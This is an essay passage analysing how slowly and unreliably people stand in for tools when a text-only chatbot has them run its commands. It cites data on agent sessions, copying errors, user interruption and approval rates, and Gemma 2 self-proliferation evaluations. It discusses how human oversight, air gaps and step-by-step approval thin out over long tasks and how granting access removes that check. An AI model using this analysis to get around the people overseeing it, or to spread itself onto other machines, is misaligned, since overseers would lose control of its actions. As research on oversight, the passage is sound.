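Records of coding agents give some idea of how much work a person takes on when replacing a tool. With a text-only model, a person would have to carry out each tool call by hand, such as running a command or editing a file. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 agent sessions from public projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) reports a similar figure outside software development, about 38 per session at a workshop where people who maintain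 biological databases used Claude Code.

The number of tool calls varies widely between sessions. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. The mean was 101 tool calls per session, but the median was 25, and one session in a hundred had more than 1,400. The median user request led to only two calls, so a person could carry out many everyday requests by hand. But the longer half of the sessions accounted for at least seven-eighths of all tool calls.

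A person would have somewhat less work than the counts suggest, because a chatbot can combine several commands into one block if the context shows that somebody is pasting them.

### The time a person adds

Suppose a task takes 200 steps, which is longer than nine in ten of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded. At two seconds per step, software finishes in just under seven minutes. If a person needs a minute per step to copy the command, run it and paste back the result, the task takes three hours and 20 minutes of their attention.

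Both rates are assumptions. The minute seems reasonable, since the median wait for a user's next message in Zhu and colleagues' logs was 1.4 minutes, and this included reading, thinking and writing a new request. Two seconds is too short for a whole step, because the model also has to write its reply, which took a median of 5.7 seconds. The median tool call took only 0.3 seconds, but a few ran for many minutes. On average, a step took about 28 seconds, so 200 steps would take

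$$200\times 28.3\text{ s}\approx 94\text{ minutes}.$$

The model's writing and the slow commands take just as long when a person is involved. Adding a minute per step brings the total to about 294 minutes, so the task takes only about three times as long, but the person has to give it more than three hours of attention.

People are also often away. One in ten waits in these logs lasted more than 20 minutes, and one in a hundred lasted about 14 hours or more. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found a similar pattern in 35,037 sessions with another coding agent. The median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, though some of these were waits for software. If each of the 200 steps waited the 47 minutes that users took to reply on average, the task would last more than six days. That estimate is too high, because users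 have little reason to hurry back when their agent has just finished a request, but a task that needs a person at every step would still stop while that person slept.

The amount of text a person can transfer matters most when they have to retype it instead of copying and pasting, for instance because the model runs on an isolated machine. In the median step, the model received 875 new tokens and wrote 214, or about 4,400 characters in total. At 200 characters per minute, retyping them would take 22 minutes, and 200 such steps would take 73 hours. An air gap therefore slows a system far more than a chat window does, as long as people respect it.

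### Copying errors

If each hand-carried step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting 200 steps all right is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. For five steps, it is about 95%.

The 99% is again an assumption, but researchers have measured the error rates of people who copy data in medical research. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from studies published between 1978 and 2008. The table applies those rates to a task done by hand.

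| How people entered the data | Errors per item | All 5 right | All 200 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed once | 0.29% | 99% | 56% |
| Typed twice and compared | 0.14% | 99% | 76% |
| Found and interpreted in medical records | 6.57% | 71% | About 1 in 800,000 |

The assumed 1% error rate is too high for plain copying and too low for instructions the user has to interpret. A user who copies a command by pasting it avoids typing mistakes, but can still miss the last line or paste into the wrong window. A user who reads "turn off caching in the settings" has to find the right setting and may pick the wrong one.

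Software is better than people at exact copying. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, a program transferred the results of 100 lung-function tests without an error, while manual entry produced six errors in 1,100 items. Five of the six errors were typing mistakes, including two wrong patient numbers.

However, errors are not really independent. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that people at one study site got 2.12% of items wrong, with about 690 items per patient. 56% of the patients' records had no errors, and the rest had an average of 33 each. If the errors had been independent, practically every record would have contained at least one. Someone working carefully may therefore get through 200 steps much more often than 13% of the time, while someone who is tired or confused may hardly ever do so.

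People can also catch and repair errors. At that site and three others, a second person's entries and a supervisor's corrections removed every known error, though a mistake that both people made would have remained. A mistyped command is often easier to repair, because it produces an error message that the user can paste into the chat. But catching the error afterward doesn't help if the command has deleted the wrong folder. If people caught and fixed nine out of ten errors, the chance of completing all 200 steps correctly would rise from 13% to $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%.

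### Refusing and noticing

Someone who carries out every step by hand at least glances at each one, while people who use agents mostly look at the results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines a turn as everything the agent does before it stops and returns control to the user. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The rate was 4.5% in Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues' *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from open-source developers.

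A turn contains about ten actions on average, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). That makes one interruption for every 110 to 220 actions, or one or two in a task of 200 steps. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing information, or because it was slow or doing too much. Few interruptions seem to have been about danger.

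People have little time to step in while the agent works, since the median turn lasted 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in *SWE-chat*. They are much more active afterwards, and Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, for example by reporting that something had failed. By then the commands had already run, whereas someone who pastes commands by hand can stop a command by not pasting it.

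Long tasks give people many chances to refuse a step. If they refused steps they carry out by hand for a chatbot as often as Claude Code users reject permission prompts, which Anthropic puts at 3%, a five-step task would finish without a refusal 86% of the time and a 200-step task 0.2% of the time. But the chatbot often responds to a refusal by suggesting another method, and someone who has pasted 50 commands may be reading them no more closely than someone who has approved 50.

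The chatbot's provider may notice less when a person does the work instead of a tool, because no harness records which commands the person ran or what happened.

### Short tasks with lasting effects

People replace tools well when a task needs a few short steps with a lasting effect, such as running one command, logging in once, sending one message or saving one page. A popular chatbot also probably has some users willing to take a single step for it, but far fewer who would spend three hours. People are poor substitutes in long loops of trial and error, where each result determines what to try next.

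A chatbot can sometimes turn such a loop into a single step. For example, it can write a script that tests 200 settings and prints the best one, so the user doesn't have to test them one at a time. This works only if a program can judge the results. If the model has to read each result, the person still has to copy it into the chat.

The strongest reply to the argument from slowness is that granting access once can end the dependence on people. If connecting an account takes five minutes and saves a minute per step, it saves time overall by the sixth step. A text-only model can't use the account, but its user can install an agent that can, and paste in the notes from the chat. If the installation takes 12 steps and each has a 99% chance of being done correctly, there is about an 89% chance that all of them are. The agent can then do the other 200 steps without anyone copying anything.

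Slowness also gives people a reason to grant access. Anthropic reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to ask for missing passwords or other access. As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to stop approving its actions one by one. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Some of this difference may reflect which users stay with the product. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they still monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

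A user can limit an agent's access by changing the password later, restricting what the account may do, or setting it to expire after a day. These measures keep some of the protection that slowness provided, but somebody has to set them up, and a person who granted access to save time may not bother.

### Carrying text and adding knowledge

Some people contribute knowledge that the model lacks, and a tool for running commands would not replace them. The comparison so far has treated the person as a slow and error-prone tool. That description nearly fits the cycling club's volunteer, since chatbots supplied both the repair and the correction to it.

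Agents with tools still benefit from this kind of help. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 code changes proposed by GitHub's Copilot agent. In 58% of cases, nobody gave the agent further instructions after the first assignment. In the rest, the median was two rounds of instructions. Projects accepted 78% of the changes that had received further instructions and 62% of the others. Developers may have given up on the worst proposals without commenting, which would produce the same difference even if their instructions had no effect.

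Anthropic's data on expertise support the same conclusion. A novice's prompt led to about five actions on average, compared with about 12 for an expert's. Novices' sessions succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so it may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went well.

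*Gemma 2* uses "expert bits" to measure how much information an expert would have to supply for a model to complete a task. This helps separate what a person knows from what they only pass along. Picking one of $N$ equally likely options supplies $\log_2 N$ bits, so an expert who points out which of eight commands is right supplies three bits, while someone who copies the command the model has already chosen supplies none.

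The Gemma Team applied the measure to ten tasks related to self-proliferation, which means setting up AI agents on other machines and obtaining the resources to keep them running. One task was to install a language model on a rented server.

| Model | Tasks completed alone | Milestones reached | Expert bits needed for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
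| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |

Ordinary English carries very roughly one bit per character, because most letters are easy to predict from the ones before. At that rate, 11,046 bits is about 1,800 words, or 180 per task. That isn't much text, but only someone who knew how to do the tasks could write it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro missed about a third fewer milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra (20 versus 29) but needed only 15% fewer bits. Apparently the milestones it gained had required little help, and the hard ones remained. These models date from 2024, and Gemma 2 couldn't install a Bitcoin wallet, the easiest task. Baumann and colleagues cite an estimate that agents now succeed at half of the coding tasks that take people 12 hours, so a current model would presumably need far fewer bits.

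The measure doesn't show how much a person's help matters. A random 12-character password of letters and digits contains $12\times\log_2 62\approx 71$ bits and takes no expertise to type, but it may make more possible than thousands of bits of advice would. Approving an action supplies at most one bit. As models improve, they should need less of people's knowledge, but a text-only model that knew exactly how to do a task would still need somebody to run the commands.
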